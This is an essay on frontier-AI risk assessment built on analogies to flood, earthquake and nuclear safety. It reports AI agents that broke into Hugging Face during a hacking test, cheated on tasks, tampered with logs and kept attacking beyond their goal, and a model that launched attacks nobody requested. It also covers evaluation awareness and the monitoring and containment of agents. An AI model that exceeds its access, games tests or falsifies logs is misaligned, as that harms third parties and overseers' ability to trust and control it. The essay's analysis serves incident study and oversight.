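The number of agents doesn't provide a frequency either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board. An analyst can't treat them as 1,200 independent trials, because they shared discoveries and influenced one another's decisions.

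It would also be wrong to add up a probability for each row of the table, because the rows are events in one sequence. The early events may even have made the later ones more likely, whereas one valve sticking in a nuclear plant does not train other valves to stick. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

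No one can say how close the incident came to something worse, either. It was an accident for Hugging Face and a precursor of more serious accidents, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The agents were looking for help with a test, and the published evidence doesn't show what they would have done if they had been given a different goal.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The criticism is fair for 27 June, when staff had both an alert and a largely correct explanation. The failed attempt of 8 May is harder to judge because later events make it stand out. The National Academy of Engineering calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it should have looked likely beforehand.

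There is little outside evidence about the early events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators spent a total of six days at the company. The account of the warnings in May and June, and of the decision to continue, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### When the instruments fail

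When a flood rises above the top of a gauge, the reading gives only a minimum height. Tests of AI have the same problem. METR, for example, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose the longest tasks in such a test take a person 20 hours. If a model completes nearly all of them, the test can show only that its time horizon is more than 20 hours. A later model might manage tasks ten times as long and get the same result. Estimates just below the test's upper limit are also unreliable if they depend on a few long tasks, because one more success or failure can change them considerably.

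Adding very hard tasks raises a test's ceiling but can also contribute to an accident, as it did with OpenAI's hacking test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods when the permitted ones failed.

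Greenblatt reports that the agents also found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. After that, a high score would have measured their ability to cheat instead of their ability to find flaws in software. The agents tried to tamper with logs too, so an investigator can't assume that a log is independent of the agents whose actions it records.

Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is often called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The evaluation will show misbehaviour in only 1 of 1,000 tests. An assessor who knew the 90% figure could correct the result, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

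Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the July incident, some agents read public documents about the test and concluded that a correct answer would not be enough to pass. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. They were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, so the further attacks could not have improved their results. An assessor therefore can't assume that evaluations always make a model look safer than it is.

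Databases that rely on the press have gaps that are harder to notice. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not publish its detailed account of those early signs until 26 August, so a search of news reports in June would have found nothing. The public learned of the break-in in July because another company was the victim. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the incident might have stayed private.

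### Proposed remedies

METR wants independent investigators to examine serious misbehaviour by AI agents, much as aviation investigators examine accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower one. The narrower investigation would help most if the investigators, rather than the developer, chose the dates to examine.

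For routine events, Sidhu and colleagues propose common monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. Wei and Heim suggest that developers could report severe incidents soon after discovery and add the causes later. If regulators want to use the reports for precursor analysis, the template should include which safeguards failed, which one stopped the event, how people noticed it and how many similar runs passed without trouble. Regulators need the last figure to distinguish ten near misses in a thousand runs from ten in a billion.

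Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that does not depend on AI companies for money, and agreements that would let it obtain data from cloud providers. Such a body might have connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's sooner, but only if both companies had shared their evidence promptly.

OpenAI has promised stricter isolation of its tests, a central incident response process and much more monitoring of the reasoning its models write out as they work. Its findings also suggest removing impossible tasks from tests, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up. Developers can compare test results with logs of similar tasks in ordinary use to find out whether models behave differently when tested.

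Better monitoring will make new records harder to compare with old ones. The US nuclear programme changed its screening rules and risk models so often that Sattison advises against using its annual reports to infer trends in overall risk. OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor catch more of this kind of behaviour, so it may find more precursors even if its agents behave no worse. It can distinguish better detection from worse behaviour by running the new monitor on stored logs from before the change, as it did when it reviewed earlier training, and by running the old monitor alongside the new one for a few months.

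## Setting limits, raising alarms and issuing warnings

Even with better monitoring, a company still has to decide which readings should make it stop. A river town makes two similar decisions. Its council sets a limit when it chooses how much flood risk to accept over the next fifty years and builds the levee to match. It sets an alarm when it chooses the water level at which people must leave their homes immediately.

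### Limits on deaths

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. People tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, but the company must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

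For an individual, HSE draws the upper line at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The lower line is 1 in a million for both. Few industries come near the upper line. In construction, for example, the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from the ALARP rule.

Under that rule, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a blast wall would prevent 0.5 deaths on average over the life of a plant, and the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million (invented figures). The benefit is £1 million. A wall costing £1.5 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to build it.

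If a measure moves risk onto other people, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the company to weigh the added risk against the benefit. The same comparison would matter for AI. A developer that stops a model from finding software flaws hampers both attackers and the defenders who would have repaired those flaws.

Limits for individuals don't show whether deaths come one at a time or all together. Safety engineers use an FN-curve for this, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Here is one for an invented plant with three possible accidents:

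| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least N deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Fire | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Gas cloud | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

HSE considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented plant meets this criterion because its chance is 1 in 20,000. The criterion comes from a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk from the local installations was just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this one may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam. It later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit.

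A regulator who wants a limit for 500 deaths has to decide how steeply the line of permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the limit is 1 in 50,000 a year. With the steeper line that Dutch regulators have used, it is 1 in 500,000. The choice depends on how much worse it is to lose many people at once, which engineers cannot calculate.

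The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits for reactors relative to the risks that people already run. A nuclear plant should increase a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the regulator also uses a subsidiary goal that engineers can estimate more easily, which is that core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Probabilistic models connect this proxy to the risk of death.

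### Designing for the worst case

For a large dam above a town, engineers often design for the "probable maximum flood" instead of a flood with a chosen return period. Hydrologists take the most extreme storms known in the region, increase their moisture to the physical maximum and place them over the river basin in the worst position to calculate the flood that the dam must survive. For an earthquake, engineers use the largest one that the known faults could produce, at the point nearest the site.

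Designing for a worst case avoids extrapolating from a short record, but engineers may set the worst case too low. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one its owner had designed for.

Touzet and colleagues call the worst-case approach deterministic. The analyst picks a few severe but credible accidents, makes pessimistic assumptions and checks whether the system survives. An airliner, for instance, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is stricter still. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as hull tests, and not on probability estimates.

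Probabilistic models and worst-case tests make up for each other's weaknesses. A probabilistic model covers thousands of accident sequences, including combinations of small failures that no worst-case list contains, but its probabilities may be wrong. A worst-case test needs no probabilities, but it covers only the accidents on its list. SaferAI's researchers therefore want both used for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is.

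They accept that nobody can do so yet, partly because a model may find a way around a rule and a developer cannot directly test a catastrophic loss of control. They recommend research into AI designs that engineers can prove are safe.

The other industries don't reduce failures to zero. A dam that can withstand the probable maximum flood may still fail because a gate jams. But a developer can already test the equipment around a model under worst-case assumptions. It could assume that the monitor has failed and the agent is trying its hardest to escape, and then require the containment to hold by itself. This equivalent of the engine test wouldn't prove the model safe, but it would give a clear pass or fail without a guess at how often agents try to escape.

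### Why a capability level is not a risk level

Frontier developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model is at the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

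*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had set the threshold at more than 100 people, rather than 50.

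The figure of 50 in California's law resembles HSE's, but only HSE attaches a frequency to it. A developer can't tell from the statute whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is "material". The law also lets developers set their own capability thresholds, though they must publish how they define them. OpenAI's framework specifies an ability, but neither a size of harm nor a probability.

Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. An invented comparison shows how much the other inputs matter:

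| | Critical model, vetted users only | High model, open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 20 million |
| Users who want to attack someone (1 in 10,000) | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| Chance that each one succeeds in a year | 20% | 0.1% |
| Serious attacks per year | 0.01 | 2 |

The weaker model causes 200 times as many attacks as the stronger one. If thieves copied and sold the stronger model, it would cause more attacks than the weaker one. The table counts only attacks that users want, so it leaves out events like the Hugging Face break-in.

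A capability level is a sensible trigger for action, even though it doesn't measure harm, because a developer can assess it before anyone is harmed. A town likewise acts on the height of the river upstream, but it has a flood map showing which houses the water will reach at that height. Nuclear regulators can similarly link core damage to deaths, while AI developers have only begun to link capability levels to harm.

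### An engineer's view of the missing number

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, considers how an oil company would judge this. MIRI is a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, and the review gives its author's own opinions. The author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes that oil companies routinely accept at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer.

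For AI, the review uses a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The author acknowledges that this is a total for the whole field, while the refinery figures are annual risks from individual sources. Spreading the 5% evenly over 50 years makes them easier to compare and gives each person a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for the public. If a sceptic divided the survey figure by ten, the risk would still be at the limit, before accounting for everyone dying together.

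The survey is weak evidence for any particular number, since the experts had no record to work from and nobody had tested their calibration. The review's criticism of developers doesn't depend on the survey. Mature industries tell decision-makers the "residual risk", the risk that remains after all the safeguards. As far as the author knew, no major AI developer had published such an estimate. Without one, outsiders can check whether a developer followed its own rules, but not how much risk those rules allow.

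### When a false alarm is worth its cost

An alarm needs a threshold as well, and meteorologists have a simple rule for finding it. Suppose acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the flood comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does. Without action, the average loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the flood. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L

If evacuating a street costs 2 and avoids a loss of 100, the town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, 19 of 20 evacuations will be false alarms. Evacuating is still worthwhile, because 20 evacuations cost 40 and the one flood would have cost 100.

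The threshold rises if the action works less well. If people tire of false alarms and the evacuation avoids a loss of only 30, while the roads and shelters cost the same, the threshold rises to 6.7% and the 5% warning is no longer worth acting on. A town that warns often has to keep its residents' trust, for example by explaining beforehand that most alarms will be false.

Warning thresholds also differ between recipients. A hospital that would have to move patients might wait for a 20% chance of flooding, while a shopkeeper can carry stock upstairs at 1%. A forecaster who announces only "warning" or "no warning" applies the same threshold to everybody.

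The rule is little help when L has no upper bound. If the loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution, so the answer depends on probabilities too small to estimate. A fixed limit is more practical in such cases. The MIRI review gives the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

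### L'Aquila

A government commission of experts met in the Italian city of L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes there. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

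The reassurance was based on incorrect physics. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 earthquake, so small tremors barely reduce the strain. Each small tremor also slightly raises the chance of a larger earthquake.

In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six other experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was largely about the reassurance, though many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. Some families customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and the prosecution argued that people who died that night had stayed inside because they had been reassured. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six others and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

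The cost-loss rule shows what the officials could have said. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake in the following week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500 (invented figures). With the costs used above, evacuating the city would be justified only if the chance were at least 1 in 50. But for a family in an old stone house who could stay with relatives at a cost of 0.1, leaving would be justified at 1 in 1,000. "We are not evacuating the city, but the danger is higher than usual and some buildings are unsafe" would have been correct advice. *Are Short-Term Evacuations Warranted?* (Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) similarly found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest ground.

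### The 2021 floods in Germany

In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, most of them in the Ahr valley. Reichstein, Frank and colleagues (2024) write in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* that the weather forecast and warning were timely and correct, but that people did not anticipate the impact or take adequate preventive measures.

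A few weeks earlier, similar weather had done almost no damage in north-eastern Germany, where the land is flatter and the sandy soil soaks up rain. A resident of the Ahr's steep valley could not have worked out from the expected rainfall alone that it would be much more dangerous there. Some flood models were also wrong because they left out debris carried by the water.

The message then had to reach people in time. Germany had no system for sending alerts to every mobile phone in an area. The Ahrweiler district ordered an evacuation only after 11 p.m., when the flood had already hit villages upstream. The order covered homes within 50 metres of the river, but the water went much further.

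Reichstein and colleagues compare a warning system to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Forecasters have begun to describe likely impacts as well as the weather, but early studies suggest that this makes little difference if people don't learn what to do. A forecast that the river will reach eight metres is less useful to a resident than a warning that the water will reach their first floor by ten and that they should go to the school on the hill now.

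### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its most capable model, the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity risk (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

The company set a low threshold for raising an alarm, and the cost-loss rule supports that choice. A few weeks' delay does far less harm than losing control of a model that can break into well-protected systems, so the company was right to act before it had proof. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September.

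Two days later OpenAI began to release Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. The Critical level therefore limited access to Astra's abilities but did not block its release. This approach makes sense if risk depends on access as well as capability, but it relies heavily on the refusals and the vetting of testers.

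The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the safeguards stopped 99 of 100 such attacks (an invented figure), an attack would still succeed in about 1 run in 340 in that scenario. To estimate the residual risk, a regulator would need the safeguards' actual success rate and an estimate of how often such situations arise in normal use.

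OpenAI also defined the levels, decided which one Astra had reached and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. A British chemical company, by contrast, has to satisfy an outside regulator. The UK institute can test a model but has no power to block its release.

### Incidents that add up

Some alarms must be raised after an AI system is released, once incidents occur. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, alert (share information or offer help) or discard.

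Three kinds of event trigger escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet: a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model, and a developer's loss of control. The researchers took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that these triggers are necessary because a developer who sees the dangerous event usually doesn't see the harm it causes, and the victims don't know where the harm came from.

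Another criterion groups incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this from EU rules that require banks to add up related computer failures. Without it, an assessor can miss a large harm made up of small ones. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 per hour. An assessor who scored each image separately might never raise an alarm. SB 53 refers to a "single incident" and has no provision for adding related incidents together.

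The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Grouping led to escalation for the Grok images and for psychological harm among chatbot users. But the paper also reports that neither case reached the required severity, level 4, in any single category of harm on the detailed scale. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scheme has no rule for combining them. An assessor who followed the scale strictly might therefore not have escalated either case.

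The trial also does not show how many false alarms the criteria would cause, because the researchers chose ten notable cases, most already known to be serious. To estimate the false alarm rate, someone would have to apply the criteria to several months of ordinary reports.

Setting alarms is even harder for harm that is always occurring. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm that went off whenever such harm existed would never stop. The researchers propose handling it as banks handle fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and raising the alarm when the figure jumps, keeps rising or crosses a fixed limit.

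The alarm threshold must stay fixed, or a slow rise in harm can go undetected. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 users a week come to serious harm and the alarm sounds at 10% above normal. If the number rises by 5% a year and the company resets "normal" every January, the number harmed each week will double in about 14 years without setting off the alarm.

### Who receives the warning

Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (2026) reports a rare public warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expected AI models to be able to overwhelm government and business cyber defences within months. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, they advised organisations to repair software faster and control who can log in to what. Unlike the people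 of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake, organisations were given advice they could act on.

Other warnings about AI reach quite different people:

| Warning | Who receives it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A capability test reaches a threshold | The developer | Delay or restrict the model |
| A critical safety incident under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Review the report and pass it to other authorities |
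| An incident with an imminent risk of death | A suitable public authority, within 24 hours | Respond with its existing powers |
| The Five Eyes warning | Governments, businesses and the public | Repair software and tighten access |

California keeps AI developers' incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but a yearly summary will come too late for a hospital that runs vulnerable software to protect itself.

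Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants a body that can connect such warnings. In the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes that AI developers and security officials meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it is true. They would send their assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response.

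Naming one responsible official is the best part of the plan. At OpenAI in June, staff understood an alert but the test continued. The council's question has a weakness, though, because a dangerous explanation can be plausible at a probability of 1% or 40%, and the cost-loss rule can justify very different actions at each. The council should record a probability for every scenario so that others can later check its judgement. Because its assessments would be classified, it would also need a separate public message for the people who have to repair the software.

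People who receive a warning also need time to act on it. In a letter of 17 November 2026 to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) wrote that testing and installing a repair across connected systems can take weeks or months. The committee urged the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring developers together with the operators of critical infrastructure, and asked for ways to protect exposed systems immediately. An executive order from June, described by The Cipher Brief, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable hacking models before release, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.

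Suppose officials discover on day 10 that a new model due for release on day 30 can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and they warn every hospital the same day. A hospital that can install the repair in two weeks will be ready before the release. One that needs two months will be exposed for 40 days. It will have to block the attack at its firewall or disconnect the affected system until the repair is in place, and someone on duty must have the authority to order that.

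## Checking whether the assessment was right

Disconnecting a hospital system for 40 days is expensive, so the hospital's managers will later want to know whether the danger was as great as officials said. If no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, the precautions may have worked or the hospital may have been lucky. An assessor of rare accidents may wait years for a single result, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning gets 365 a year and can soon check whether it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

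### What quiet years can show

Suppose a company's risk model predicts 0.1 accidents a year from its AI agent, and five years pass without one (all the numbers in this example are invented). If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a quiet period is e^(−rate × years):

| True rate | Accidents per year | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the prediction | 0.01 | 95% |
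| As predicted | 0.1 | 61% |
| Twice the prediction | 0.2 | 37% |
| Ten times the prediction | 1 | 0.7% |

After five quiet years, the company can fairly conclude that the true rate is not ten times the prediction. But five quiet years would be unsurprising if the true rate were twice the prediction. At that doubled rate, the chance of a quiet period falls to 5% only after 15 years, and by then the company will have replaced the agent many times. Quiet years are equally weak evidence that a model is too pessimistic.

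More data would make it easier to check the risk model. If 20 similar companies used the same model for five years, it would predict a total of ten accidents. The chance of 16 or more would be 5% if the model was right and 84% if the true rate was twice as high. This test works only if the companies' accidents are independent. If the companies' agents all run on the same AI model, one flaw could cause many accidents.

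A single company can test parts of its estimate by counting precursors to accidents. Suppose its estimate of 0.1 accidents a year comes from one containment failure a year, multiplied by a 10% chance that the monitor misses it. The company should then see about five containment failures in five years. If it sees 12, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because a correct estimate would give only a 0.5% chance of 12 or more. The accident record alone would probably not have revealed this error. At the observed rate, the company should expect 0.24 accidents a year, and it would still have a 30% chance of five years without one.

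### Forecasts registered in advance

Magnitude 6 earthquakes had struck near Parkfield, California, about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) notes that a review committee nevertheless complained of the "misconception" that the experiment had failed. Outsiders could judge for themselves whether it had failed, because the prediction specified a place, a size and a deadline.

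Seismologists now make such predictions routinely. Since 2007, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has compared forecasts with the earthquakes that follow. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (2018) explains that testing centres on four continents do this automatically. CSEP fixes the statistical tests and data sources in advance, so modellers can't adjust a forecast afterwards or pick the test on which it scores best. By 2018 it was evaluating more than 400 models and model versions, according to *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (2018).

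One basic test compares the number of earthquakes that occur with the number forecast. If a model correctly forecasts an average of 10, the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 300, assuming that earthquakes are independent. Aftershocks come in clusters, so a fair test has to allow for more variation than independent earthquakes would show. Other tests compare locations and magnitudes with the forecast.

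*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports the results for 27 models that produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018. California had 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more in that time. Roughly a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with the locations and 95% with the magnitudes. The magnitude test is probably the easiest, since the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones varies little. Newer models did better than older ones, which suggests testing helps modellers improve.

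Testing on new events also identifies models that only fit past data. Some hybrid models for California, which combine several forecasts, had beaten the best single model on old earthquakes, but none did significantly better on later ones. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) published the forecasts and open software for others to use, since anyone may doubt the scoring, in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts in California*.

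These tests provide little evidence about the largest earthquakes, so a model can pass every test and still be wrong about magnitude 8 earthquakes. By the tenfold rule, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more should include about six of magnitude 6 and fewer than one of magnitude 7.

### The dispute over Japan's hazard map

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast caused a tsunami that flowed over 10-metre sea walls. More than 19,000 people died or went missing. According to Stein and colleagues, the government's 2010 hazard map had shown less than a 0.1% chance of such strong shaking in the area over 30 years.

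The mapmakers had expected a large earthquake off Tohoku, but of about magnitude 7.5, which releases roughly 150 times less energy than the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck in 2011. They assumed that the segments of the undersea trench would break separately, but five broke together. A theory from 1980 held that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where a young plate sinks quickly beneath another, and the short record of earthquakes seemed to confirm it. The mapmakers had not yet taken into account the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, which contradicted the theory, or the traces geologists had found of a huge tsunami that hit Tohoku in 869.

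Stein and colleagues argue that the problem is general, citing destructive earthquakes that struck supposedly safer areas in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010. They say governments adopted hazard maps without testing them rigorously, and that the maps depend heavily on their makers' preconceptions. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainties and compare each map with a crude alternative, such as one that shows the same hazard everywhere. Geller went further in 2011 and wrote that Japan should discard its map and the methods used to make it.

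The seismologists Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground shakes at a given site. Geller had marked the deadly earthquakes since 1979 on the map and found them in low-probability areas, but the map shows the chance of strong shaking, which can reach places far from an earthquake's origin. Iervolino (2013) argued in *Probabilities and Fallacies* that no individual earthquake can validate a hazard map.

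Simple arithmetic supports Iervolino. If 1,000 separate places each have a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years, on average one of them should have it. Someone who looks only at that place will think the map failed. Stein and colleagues accept that judging the maps only by the large earthquakes that happened is unfair. Later simulations in *How Good Should We Expect Earthquake Hazard Maps for Continental Interiors to Be?* (Stein, Vanneste and colleagues, 2017) showed that individual shaking histories vary widely even when the map is correct.

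But if one earthquake can't show that a map is wrong, mapmakers need to specify what results would. The Japanese map can also be faulted no matter how unlikely the 2011 earthquake was, because its makers had ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake at Tohoku. That assumption would have been wrong even if the earthquake had come a thousand years later.

To test maps, Stein and colleagues propose a "skill score" borrowed from weather forecasting. The tester squares the difference between the predicted and the strongest observed shaking at each place, averages the squares and compares the result with that of a crude map:

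skill = 1 − (error of the map) / (error of the crude map)

Here is an invented example, with shaking on an arbitrary scale:

| Town | Detailed map | Uniform map | Strongest shaking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 9 for the detailed map and 5 for the uniform one, so the skill is 1 − 9/5 = −0.8. A negative score means the detailed map did worse than assuming the same hazard everywhere.

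How well a hazard map appears to perform depends on the score used. Many maps show a level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, so most places should stay well below it, and the skill score penalises a correct map for that. A tester could instead check whether shaking exceeds the mapped level in about 10% of places, but a uniform map can pass that test and still be useless for deciding which town to strengthen first. Innovations Report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* describes a study in which uniform and randomised versions of Japan's map beat the published one on the most commonly used measure, although another measure might rank them differently.

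The Eos article *Seismic hazard assessment* (Ross Stein and Stirling, 2015) describes four workshops in Colorado in 2013 and 2014, where critics and modellers each had to promise to admit the weaknesses of their own position. One outcome was a comparison of successive US hazard models with shaking recorded in California. For strong shaking, each new model matched the data better than the last. However, the test used past data, which later modellers may have known, and the result depended on how the researchers grouped the observations. The participants also agreed that the largest magnitude a modeller assigns to a fault, the assumption that had failed at Tohoku, is among the least defensible parts of a hazard model.

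### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. Before the Reactor Safety Study began, Stephen Hanauer of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists the faults critics found in the study when it appeared in 1975: unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review.

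Congressman Morris Udall was among those with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an outside review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis (NRC statement, January 1979). The reviewers praised the method of fault trees and event trees but called some of the calculations "indefensible" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had understated the uncertainty. According to an NRC history, they also criticised the summary's "soothing tones".

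The commission accepted the findings and withdrew its endorsement in January 1979. *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described the decision as a boost for opponents of nuclear power. The industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

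Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident supported the Reactor Safety Study's finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe bursts that worried regulators most, although the study had not examined that plant.

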